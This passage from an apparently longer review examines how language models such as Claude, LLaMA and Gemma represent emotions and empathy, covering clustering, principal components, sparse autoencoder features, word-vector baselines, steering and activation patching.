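| Despair and Shame | 32 | grief-stricken, guilty, nostalgic |

"Empathetic", "sympathetic", "compassionate", "kind" and "loving" are all in the Compassionate Gratitude cluster. Almost all of the other ten words in it describe pleasant states: "fulfilled", "grateful", "hope", "hopeful", "inspired", "rejuvenated", "relieved", "satisfied", "sentimental" and "thankful". The feelings an empathetic person might share with someone in trouble are in other clusters, with "distressed", "upset" and "worried" in Fear and Overwhelm, and "sad" and "hurt" in Despair and Shame. Claude's vector for "empathetic" therefore seems to have more to do with warmth than with sharing someone's pain. The clusters also don't reflect psychologists' distinction between empathy and sympathy.

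This conclusion is tentative because the clusters are coarse. K-means puts every word in exactly one group, and two words in the same group can be further apart than two words in different groups. With a larger k, the five words for caring about others might have separated from gratitude and relief. Some placements are also hard to explain, such as "vengeful" with "proud", or "infatuated" with despair.

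### Pleasantness and intensity

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Principal components can show whether a model's emotion vectors vary in the same ways. Suppose the vectors for four emotions were joy (3, 1), calm (2, −1), panic (−3, 1) and gloom (−2, −1). The first entries have a variance of 6.5, the second entries have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component therefore lies along the first entry, accounts for 6.5 / 7.5 = 87 per cent of the variance, and separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. The second component separates intense emotions from mild ones.

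The result depends on which emotions are in the set. If the set held only panic and gloom, their vectors would differ by 1 in the first entry and by 2 in the second, so the first component would mostly measure intensity.

For the 171 vectors in Claude, the first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and ran from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. Using human ratings of 45 of the words from an earlier study, Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between position on the first component and rated pleasantness, and of 0.66 between position on the second and rated arousal. Squared, these correlations mean that the ratings account for about 66 per cent of the variation in position on the first component and 44 per cent on the second.

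The two components together leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, so valence and arousal are only a rough summary of the vectors. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and intense, but k-means put them in different clusters. The researchers compared the similarities between emotions at 14 layers and found that the pattern stayed fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

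The researchers did not find this arrangement surprising. They expect a simple embedding model to show something similar when applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. The same arrangement follows from the distributional account, because words such as "joy" and "excitement" occur in similar contexts. The valence and arousal axes are therefore evidence that the vectors represent emotion, but not that Claude has learned more about emotions than which words occur together.

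### Other models and languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for a shared emotion space in LLaMA 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They used neutral sentences and versions rewritten to express particular emotions. They averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens, then found the principal components of these averages. They had nine labels, including "envy", "excitement" and "neutral", but none for empathy.

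In LLaMA, the first component resembled valence. The researchers interpreted the second as dominance, a sense of being in control, and the fourth as arousal. They based these interpretations on the order of the nine emotions along each component, which is weaker evidence than a correlation with human ratings. The dominance interpretation is especially doubtful because the first and second components both have happiness and surprise at one end and fear at the other, so the second may partly measure valence again. Arousal was the second component in Claude and the fourth in LLaMA, but this doesn't show that the models differ, because the two studies used different sets of emotions.

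Reichman and colleagues then tested whether the space found with the rewritten sentences also fitted eight sets of human-labelled texts in six languages. These included English tweets and headlines, Hindi short stories, French texts for children and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They used linear regression to align the two spaces, then compared the average position of each emotion. The average cosine similarity between corresponding positions was 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model.

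The models differ greatly despite these high similarities. Regression can rotate and stretch one space to fit another, so a stricter test is whether the distances between texts stay in proportion. They mostly did in the base version of LLaMA, which had only next-token training. In the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, the average cosine similarity was 0.90, but the distances were so distorted that Reichman and colleagues call the spaces for different datasets essentially mutually unintelligible.

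Probes in the shared space also gave mixed results. Average accuracy was between 42 and 46 per cent for every model, well above the 11 per cent expected from guessing among nine labels. But on one collection of English and Spanish tweets, four of the five models scored only 11 per cent. The evidence supports an emotion space that some datasets and layers share, a weaker conclusion than the "universal emotional subspace" the researchers claim.

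Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, compared directions instead of whole spaces. For each of six emotions, they used up to 200 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair expressing that emotion and the other a different one. They report that directions from different datasets had high cosine similarities in LLaMA 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B, and that a direction from one dataset classified texts from another with little loss of accuracy. Individual neurons in the feed-forward networks were much less consistent across datasets than the directions were. For each dataset, they found roughly 100 to 200 emotion-specific neurons per layer, but the datasets shared only about ten of them.

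Their probes also classified emotions more accurately in text written by a language model than in tweets. Without any instruction in the prompt, a probe on the last layer of LLaMA 3.1-8B was right for 95 per cent of the model-written texts but only 54 per cent of the tweets. Asking the model to identify the emotion raised the figure for tweets to 79 per cent. The vectors for Claude came from stories written by Claude, so they may represent emotion better in clear, conventional portrayals than in ordinary messages.

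How emotion concepts are arranged in Claude probably comes mostly from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues measured activation along the emotion vectors just before the model's reply, both in Claude and in the version from before it was trained as an assistant. Across emotions, the two versions' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. When a user described giving up friends and family for the chatbot, the vectors for "empathetic" and "loving" were highly active in both. The researchers used the same vectors for both versions, so they didn't test whether the earlier version would have produced different ones. Even so, the result suggests that an experiment on definitions should change the pretraining text.

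### Whose emotion a vector represents

Empathy involves two people, so a model needs to distinguish the speaker's emotion from the listener's. To study this, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each. They then computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's.

For the same emotion, the vector for the current speaker was almost at right angles to the vector for the other speaker. Results were similar whether the current speaker was the person or the assistant, and also for two characters with ordinary names. The 171 emotions also resembled one another in much the same pattern in both sets of vectors. Claude therefore seems to have two copies of a similar arrangement in different directions of activation space, one for whoever is speaking and one for whoever is not.

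The vector for the other speaker's emotion also seems to partly represent the current speaker's reaction to it. The next table lists the current-speaker vectors most similar to four of the other-speaker vectors, with their cosine similarities.

| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar emotions of the current speaker |
|---|---|
| Angry | sorry (0.36), guilty (0.34), docile (0.33) |
| Afraid | valiant (0.27), paranoid (0.25), vigilant (0.22) |
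| Loving | grief-stricken (0.30), heartbroken (0.26), overwhelmed (0.23) |
| Nervous | impatient (0.33), grumpy (0.32), irritated (0.30) |

Being brave when someone else is frightened looks protective. "Afraid" was also on the longer list for a frightened speaker, at 0.21, which looks more like emotional contagion. Impatience with a nervous person fits neither description. Across all the emotions, when one speaker's emotion was intense, the other's tended to be calmer (a correlation of −0.47), while the pleasantness of the two speakers' emotions was almost unrelated.

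The researchers then steered Claude with these vectors after the greeting "Hi, Claude." When they added the vector for a frightened other speaker, Claude told the user that they were safe. The vector for an angry speaker produced an apology. The vector for a nervous speaker produced reassurance, although the vectors most similar to it were for impatience and irritation, so similarity did not predict the effect well in that case. Some of the steered replies made little sense, and the researchers note that the similarities may partly reflect how Claude wrote the dialogues. Still, these vectors represent another person's emotion separately from the speaker's own and change the reply, which makes them closer to the structure of empathy than the vector for the word "empathetic" is.

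Sofroniew and colleagues describe these vectors as "local" because they represent the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text. None of them tracks one character's emotion throughout a conversation. If Claude writes a story, for example, they represent the character's emotions for a while and may then go back to representing the assistant's.

The researchers also looked for a more lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which an opening description gave a character's emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. They tested whether a probe could identify the emotion from 15 options, where chance accuracy was 7 per cent. The probe was right 76 per cent of the time when the character hid the emotion, and 39 per cent when the character discussed a neutral topic without expressing it. But its activations were very low on a large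 set of ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest activations had little recognisable emotional content. The probe had probably learned patterns specific to the generated dialogues.

Despite this negative result, Claude can still recover what a character feels later in a text. When sentences gave two people different emotions and then mentioned each of them again, the vector for each person's emotion became active again at the later mention. Attention can retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't need to store it at every token in between. The researchers add that a lasting state could also exist in a nonlinear form that their probes would miss.

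### Directions without a list of words

The researchers in all these studies decided in advance which emotions to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation h from a language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation with 4,096 entries, the dictionary might contain 65,536 directions. The autoencoder first computes a number for each direction,

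f(i) = max(0, e(i) · h + b(i))

and then uses these numbers to rebuild the activation:

ĥ = c + f(1)d(1) + … + f(m)d(m)

The vectors d(i) are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1, and the vectors e(i) detect when to use them. The numbers b(i) and the vector c are learned adjustments. A feature is one entry in this dictionary, and f(i) is its activation on a particular token. In the standard version, training adjusts all these quantities to make the following as small as possible over a large number of activations:

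|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f(1) + … + f(m))

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second penalises large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. Either way, training favours an accurate description of the activations that uses few active features, and the formula does not require a feature to match a human concept.

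Sofroniew and colleagues cite a study in which Wu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract emotion features. Valence and arousal were again the main axes, so these axes do not depend on building a vector for each emotion word. The features also predicted human ratings of emotional words in several languages. The researchers still had to decide which features were about emotion, so the analysis used labels, but at a later stage.

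### What a feature's label is worth

A new feature has only a number. To name it, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model reads them and suggests a short label. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for open models such as LLaMA 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B, so it is easy to search for a feature labelled "empathy". The meaning of such a label depends on the texts used to choose it. The next table shows two invented features that could both get this label.

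| Text | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy is a key skill for managers. | 9 | 0 |
| The poster listed honesty, empathy and thrift. | 8 | 0 |
| I'm so sorry. That sounds exhausting. | 0 | 7 |
| We're sorry that your parcel is late. | 0 | 6 |
| He had buried a parent himself, so he let her talk. | 0 | 0 |

Feature A responds to the word "empathy", and feature B responds to apologetic phrases. If B's highest activations all came from a support forum, the label "empathy" would look right. The parcel message would show that the label is wrong, but only to someone who also read texts with slightly lower activations. Neither feature responds to the last text, which describes empathy without any of the usual phrases. Someone who read only the top texts would miss this, so a proper test also needs a separate set of empathic and non-empathic texts.

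Sofroniew and colleagues corrected a label of this kind, though for vectors made by averaging activations. They generated dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another, such as a man who is desperate after losing a promotion but discusses it calmly. They averaged activations by the hidden emotion, hoping to find a representation of what the character felt. The tokens that the "anger" vector raised most were related to anger, so they would have suggested the label "anger". But the texts with the highest activations included people saying they were not angry in situations where they might well have been.

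The researchers concluded that the vector represented deflecting anger, and steering supported this. When they added the corresponding vector for fear to a story about a man with a death threat, he replied, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." These vectors also had very low cosine similarities with the original vectors for the same emotions. A label for an empathy feature needs the same checks, because a list of associated words can indicate the right topic but still mislead about what the feature represents.

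### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-labelled feature may not correspond to a whole concept. One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Suppose that the activation is (3, 1) for a kind reply to someone in mourning and (3, −1) for a kind reply to someone who has lost a job. With λ = 0.1, three possible dictionaries have these losses for each reply, ignoring small adjustments that training would make:

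| Directions in the dictionary | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Kindness and two differences: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One for each kind of reply: (0.95, 0.32), (0.95, −0.32) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The dictionary with a separate direction for each type of reply has the lowest loss, because it needs only one active feature at a time. It has no feature for kindness in general, although the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Both activations extend 3 units along (1, 0), and a difference of means between kind and neutral replies could find that shared direction. A researcher who found only the two features might miss it and conclude that the model has no general representation of kindness.

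In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate in some cases it should cover. Suppose a comforting reply adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and a condolence, which is always comforting, adds a further (0, 1). If the dictionary contains these two directions, a condolence activates both features, with activations that add up to 2. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, a condolence activates only that feature, with an activation of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector exactly, but the second has the smaller penalty. Its "comfort" feature is active for every comforting reply except condolences, which many people would consider the clearest case.

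An autoencoder feature can be inactive even though the model represents the concept, which can mislead experiments on empathy. If the "comfort" feature is inactive when the model writes condolences, ablating it would leave them unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model writes them without representing comfort. The problem lies in the autoencoder's dictionary, since the model's activations in this example always contain the direction for comfort.

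### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. The survey by Lee and colleagues reported that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle with seven evenly spaced points, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so a model that uses the circle to count forwards or backwards needs both coordinates.

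A sparse autoencoder could still give each day its own feature. Those seven features would identify the day correctly, but a list of them would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. That order is visible only in the angles between the features. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday also misses the order, because the halfway point is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre of the circle, where there is no day.

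Valence and arousal also form a plane, and psychologists call one arrangement of emotions around it a circumplex. Each axis has its own meaning, since an emotion can become more intense without becoming more or less pleasant, so we can describe the plane as two separate directions. Splitting the circle of days this way would lose its circular structure, because its coordinates don't have separate meanings.

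Empathy may also need more than one dimension because the appropriate emotion depends on what the other person feels. Suppose x is 1 if the other person has good news and −1 if they have bad news, and y is 1 for a cheerful reply and −1 for a sad one. The replies that match the other person's mood are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those that don't are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the two pairs.

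A model could still detect the match by computing the product xy, which is 1 for both matching replies and −1 for the others. If it added the result to the activation along a new direction, a linear probe could find the match in later layers but not in earlier ones. So if a probe found no direction for a concept that relates two people's emotions, that would be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

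### When the descriptions conflict

The vector for "empathetic" is a direction. It also belongs to a cluster of neighbouring vectors and lies in the subspace that the emotion vectors span, which is the set of all points that can be reached by adding multiples of those vectors. A sparse autoencoder might have a feature that points in nearly the same direction.

The descriptions conflict when they predict different results for the same experiment. If emotions were only positions on the valence and arousal axes, steering with just those two components of an emotion vector would work as well as steering with the whole vector. Reichman and colleagues ran a related test with a larger subspace. They trained a small network to shift LLaMA's activations within 40 dimensions of the emotion space so that the model would name an intended emotion, and the share of texts for which it did so rose from 8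 to 84 per cent. Because the network was trained to produce that answer, the result shows that changes within the subspace can control what the model names, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the subspace this way.

Steering could also help distinguish clusters from axes. Gradually replacing the "compassionate" vector with the "grateful" vector while steering should change the model's replies abruptly at some point if the two concepts are separate categories, but gradually if they are positions on a continuous scale.

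A model might represent empathy with one general direction or several specific features, and removing a direction could help distinguish the two. If the model used a general direction for kind replies, removing it should make condolences and encouragement less kind by similar amounts. If it used separate representations that pointed in similar directions, removing the part they share could leave much of the kindness in both.

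## Whether a decoded direction is a concept or only its vocabulary

Stories about grief and stories about joy use different words, even when neither "grief" nor "joy" appears in them. A probe could tell them apart by those words alone, so a direction that separates the stories might represent only the vocabulary that usually goes with an emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much vocabulary could explain by repeating published probing studies with static word embeddings in place of the language models' activations.

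### What an average of words can detect

Barenholtz represented each text by the average of its words' vectors. The average ignores word order, and no network processes the text. A text's score along any direction is therefore the average of its words' scores. On a direction for desperation, for example, "evicted" and "begged" might score 3, "debt" 2, "kettle" −1, "garden" −2 and every other word 0.

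| Sentence | Sum of word scores | Average over 8 words |
|---|---|---|
| Evicted and in debt, he begged his brother. | 8 | 1.0 |
| He filled the kettle and watched the garden. | −3 | −0.4 |

Neither sentence contains "desperate", but the first is full of words that often occur near it. The same is true of the stories used to derive Claude's emotion vectors. One example that Sofroniew and colleagues give for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. The instruction not to name the emotion kept out the word "desperate", but not "arrest" or other words that often occur near "desperate".

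Claude's original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They cover 12 emotions, and the stories that were kept are not supposed to name their emotion. Barenholtz computed a direction for each emotion from stories on three-quarters of the topics, then tested the directions on 188 stories about the remaining topics. Barenholtz also computed a second set of directions from only the static vectors for the 12 emotion words. The ranges below cover three sets of embeddings.

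| Source of the directions | AUROC | Correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Emotion words alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Uniform guessing | 0.50 | 8.3% |

The second row is more surprising. A vector for "guilty", computed from the words that appear near it in ordinary text, can pick out stories about guilt that don't contain the word. The distributional account would predict this, since the stories use the words that usually appear near "guilty".

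The stories might be unusually easy to classify, because a model that must avoid naming an emotion has to include many other signs of it. Barenholtz therefore also used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82. Excluding every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form removed about a quarter of the comments and lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

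Barenholtz did not run a language model on the same emotion stories, so the results give a minimum that any model should beat, but not how much Claude would beat it by. They do show that neither of two common safeguards, banning the emotion word and testing on new topics, rules out an explanation from vocabulary.

### The arrangement of emotions before the first layer

A language model has its own table of fixed vectors, called embeddings, which are the input to its first layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the procedure that produced Claude's 171 emotion vectors to Gemma 2 27B, a model trained only to predict the next token, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Hollowell then computed a second set of vectors by averaging the embeddings of the stories' tokens, without running any layers. The next table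 compares this second set with the vectors from layer 31 of 46.

| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with rated pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with rated arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.954 | 0.965 |

The similarity between "compassionate" and "empathetic" was nearly as high before the first layer as after thirty-one layers. It mostly reflects that Claude uses almost the same words to write about both kinds of character. Shared vocabulary could also explain why "empathetic" is grouped with "kind" and "compassionate" in Claude's own vectors, so the grouping is weak evidence that a model has worked out how these concepts are related.

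Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because it reports arousal only along the second component. Hollowell also cites earlier work that recovered human ratings of arousal from static word embeddings, although arousal was not among the embeddings' leading components. The layers may therefore have made arousal more prominent without creating the representation.

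Emotion vectors are not simple detectors of emotion words, though. When Hollowell ran ordinary documents through Gemma, a vector's highest activation fell on its own emotion word only 6.1 per cent of the time, even in documents that contained the word. But at least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on a token with no conceptual content of its own, so the single highest activation is a poor guide to what a vector represents.

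### Where language models do better

For pain, Barenholtz's comparison used sentences from a 2026 study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who reported a "pain axis" in 25 open models. Each sentence describes a situation and ends with "I feel:". Averaged word vectors separated painful situations from others, including frightening ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, and the best classifier based on surface features such as keywords scored 0.73.

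The language models had a clearer advantage when pain was compared with intense positive experiences. All 25 models reportedly separated the two, but the word averages did so only weakly, at 0.66 to 0.71. The averages did well on sentences about painless injuries, scoring them far below the painful ones. This test may not require understanding the whole sentence, because a writer describing a painless injury will probably use words such as "numb".

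Geography allows a larger test with exact right answers. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could predict the coordinates of nearly 40,000 places from LLaMA-2's activations on their names. The predictions accounted for 88 to 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates (R²), compared with 50 to 59 percent when the probes used averaged word vectors. Some of the clues in the word vectors are indirect. The names of eastern places, for example, are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those of western places are closer to American universities.

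Much of LLaMA-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, predictions from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude, though these were still higher than the 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, a set of word vectors.

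Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. Barenholtz also tried static vectors with one entry for each Wikipedia article, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas no longer shared a vector. These reached an R² of 0.79, but their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 758 for LLaMA-2. They also had an unfair advantage over a language model, which has to work out which place a name refers to.

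In the hardest test, Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data. The predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the average, for both LLaMA-2 and the static vectors. A probe that had learned a map should have done better. The equivalent for empathy would be to compute the direction without any conversations about bereavement, for example, and then test it on those conversations. Holding out random conversations is a much easier test because similar ones remain in the data used to compute the direction.

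None of this shows that language models lack concepts, since the distributional account predicts that their activations will contain such associations. But an average of word vectors cannot be a usable concept, because it fails when the individual words are misleading and it has no effect on what a model does.

### Changing the meaning while keeping the words

Sofroniew and colleagues changed the meaning of a message by changing the dose of Tylenol it mentioned. In the message about back pain, Claude's "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose. In another version, the user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The vocabulary is cheerful and almost identical at both doses.

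The message has about 25 words, so changing one of them would move the average of its word vectors by only about a twenty-fifth of the difference between the two words' vectors. The word "8000mg" would also add the same amount to the fear score of every 25-word message that contained it, whatever substance the dose referred to.

In Claude, however, the early layers showed no clear difference in the activation of the "terrified" vector between the two doses at the number itself. The difference grew in later layers and was pronounced just before the reply. The higher number was evidently alarming only in combination with the rest of the message.

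This rules out fixed associations with single words, but not with combinations of words. Claude's training text probably included many warnings about Tylenol overdoses, so Claude could have learned to associate a large dose of Tylenol with words such as "emergency". A stricter test would use an invented drug, give its safe limit early in the message and vary the dose. If the "terrified" vector's activation rose only when the dose exceeded that limit, familiarity with the drug could not explain the rise.

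An average of word scores also fails on negation. Suppose that "afraid" scores 6 on a fear direction, "calm" scores −3, and every other word scores 0. "I am feeling afraid" averages 1.5. "I am not feeling afraid" averages 1.2, which is lower only because the sentence has one more word. Giving "not" a score of −6 would bring that average down to 0, but it would also lower "I am not feeling calm" from −0.6 to −1.8, when that sentence should suggest more fear than "I am feeling calm". No fixed score for "not" can work, because its effect depends on what it negates.

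Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements like "feeling X" and "not feeling X". At the emotion word, the vector for that emotion was active in the early layers in both cases. In the late layers, it stayed strongly active for the plain statement but dropped almost to zero for the negated one. This agrees with the result for "You never fail" in the sentiment study. The model has to combine "not" with the emotion word to produce this difference, but the combination is common enough that a model could learn it without representing much about emotions.

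An experiment on whether the active emotion belongs to the user or to Claude's reply comes closer to empathy. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who has sharp chest pains but is sure they are nothing to worry about. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply. Only the label that introduces the reply comes between these points, so averaging all the words up to each point would give almost the same scores. In Claude, the scores at the two points had a correlation of only 0.11.

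The score for the "loving" vector rose between the end of the user's message and the point just before the reply for all eight messages, whatever the user was feeling. Scores just before the reply also correlated more strongly with scores during the reply (0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59). Claude had therefore computed something about its reply before writing any of it.

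The model could still be representing only vocabulary. When it is about to write "I'm concerned", it needs activations that make those words likely, and a vector derived from stories about loving people may respond to those activations. To separate a caring response from a plan to use caring words, researchers would need replies that show care without the usual phrases, such as a short instruction to go to hospital now.

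### Steering a choice between A and B

Adding an emotion vector often makes a model write more words about that emotion. This is not strong evidence that the vector represents a concept, because it could be raising the logits of those words directly through the unembedding. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by having Claude choose between two activities labelled A and B, so that neither answer was an emotion word.

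The study compared every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons, and used Claude's choices to compute an Elo score for each activity. Elo scores come from chess, where the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

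They next asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated on the words describing it. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ones (−0.74). These correlations could come from vocabulary, since a description of fraud contains unpleasant words.

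In the steering experiment, the researchers kept the descriptions the same but added a vector to the activations for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being preferred to another would have a 77 per cent chance after a rise of 212 points and a 15 per cent chance after a fall of 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with each vector closely followed that vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

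Claude therefore uses these directions when it makes a choice, which a probe cannot establish. But the experiment does not show that it uses each emotion separately. Most of the 35 effects could come from one shared component for pleasantness, with pleasant emotions raising the scores and unpleasant ones lowering them. To test whether the directions carry more than pleasantness, an experiment could compare two equally pleasant emotions, such as pride and gratitude, on choices they should affect differently.

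### Moving a meaning between texts

Activation patching replaces a whole activation with one from another text and lets the model continue. If the output changes to match the other text, the activation carried information that the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that patching could make a model give one example's emotion as its answer for another. Patching worked mainly in the middle layers, and larger models needed it across more consecutive layers.

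Such a transfer could still move an activation that depends on emotional keywords. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers took activations from texts full of such keywords and inserted them while the model processed texts without any. The inserted activations had an effect in all 17 pairs with different emotions, such as rage and grief, but they did not transfer a particular emotion. The paper concludes that they carried only the information that the text was emotional. The two kinds of text therefore share a representation that does not depend on keywords, but it may be much less specific than a concept such as grief. The test for texts with the same emotion had only eight pairs, so its results are too uncertain to support a further conclusion.

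Translation separates concepts from vocabulary further, because a French word and its Chinese equivalent usually look nothing alike and occur next to different words. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 prompts containing five example translations and a new word to translate. In one prompt, the new word was German for "book", to be translated into Italian. In another, it was French for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

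| Layers where they inserted the activation | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

The model determined the output language a few layers before the meaning, so the two could vary separately. When the researchers instead replaced the activations at the word to be translated, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct translation for either text.

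This result left open whether the model represented the meaning of "book" in general or only the German word. If an activation is the sum of a meaning and a language,

h = h(book) + h(German)

then averaging the activations for "book" over several languages leaves the first part intact and blends only the second. If each language had its own representation of the meaning, the average should be a confusing mixture. Dumas and colleagues averaged over five pairs of languages, and the model became more likely to produce the correct Chinese word. They found the same improvement in other models, including Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3 8B.

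They also inserted the averages into a prompt for a dictionary definition. The model wrote definitions about as close to the real ones as when it received the word itself, as measured by a separate model that compares sentence meanings. The first model could therefore use the representation for a task other than translation. The experiment only used concepts from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture, and Dumas and colleagues note that more complex concepts might behave differently.

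*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 398 nouns, including abstract ones such as "poverty", and to 26 saved versions of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Patching with averages from other languages worked early in pretraining. For most language pairs, it gave translations at least as accurate as ordinary translation.

But people who read the outputs found that some of the improvement had other causes. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging its representation with those of words from other languages favours the meaning they share. The model also sometimes copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, and patching made it write "tower". In both cases, patching could improve the answer without improving the model's representation of the concept. Patching was least reliable for rare words.

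Many of the errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt". We would also expect associations to produce these errors, because the two words occur in similar contexts. There is strong evidence that these models share representations between languages, and that a single language's vocabulary cannot explain them. But it does not show that the representations contain more than associations learned across many languages. EuroLLM's training text also included translated passages from the beginning. These indicate fairly directly that two words mean the same thing, so the experiment cannot show that ordinary use would have been enough.

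Emotion research has a partial equivalent. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computed vectors that represent the task of classifying emotions, using examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in LLaMA 3.1-8B, and a vector from one language worked in another. But because these vectors represent the task rather than any particular emotion, they could be identical in every language even if the model represented fear differently in each.

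### What researchers have tested for empathy

Most of the tests that averaged word vectors would fail are missing from the three studies of empathy directions.

| Test | Could an average of words pass? | Result for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts without the obvious words | Yes | Passed in Phi-3-mini |
| Beat averaged word vectors on the same texts | No | Not tested |
| Respond to a change of meaning with almost the same words | No | Not tested |
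| Respond correctly to negation | No | Not tested |
| Change the model's output by steering | No | Partial effects |
| Transfer between languages by patching | No | Not tested |

The first result, which Cadile got by replacing empathy words, is weaker evidence than it seemed. Averaged word vectors might have passed the same test, since leaving out emotion words hardly affected them in GoEmotions.

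Jisun's surface-text control is the closest any of the studies came to the static baseline, but its summary vectors can reflect word order as well as vocabulary. A direct comparison with averaged word vectors would still be useful, and it needs only the texts and a public set of embeddings.

In the steering experiments for empathy, added sympathetic phrases could have raised the scores, which could not happen when the model chose between A and B. Ha and colleagues found that their direction for emotional reactions partly carried over to a second collection of conversations, EmpatheticDialogues. This makes it less likely that the direction depends on one forum's style, but sympathetic phrases are common in both collections, so it may still depend on those phrases.

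Another of Jisun's results is evidence against a single concept of understanding behind both reading and writing. Jisun computed one cognitive direction from before the model replied and another from the tokens of its replies to exchanges with strong or absent interpretations. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.13 to 0.20. This comparison is loose, because directions at different layers and tokens can differ even if they represent the same thing, but the shared label "cognitive empathy" would suggest a higher similarity. In Dumas and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, representations from translation texts and definition texts worked about equally well.

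Testing whether a reply suits the message would get closer to what makes empathy different from warmth. Suppose a user writes either "The tumour has gone" or "The tumour has grown", and the reply is either "You must be so relieved" or "You must be so frightened". The reply suits the message in two of the four possible exchanges.

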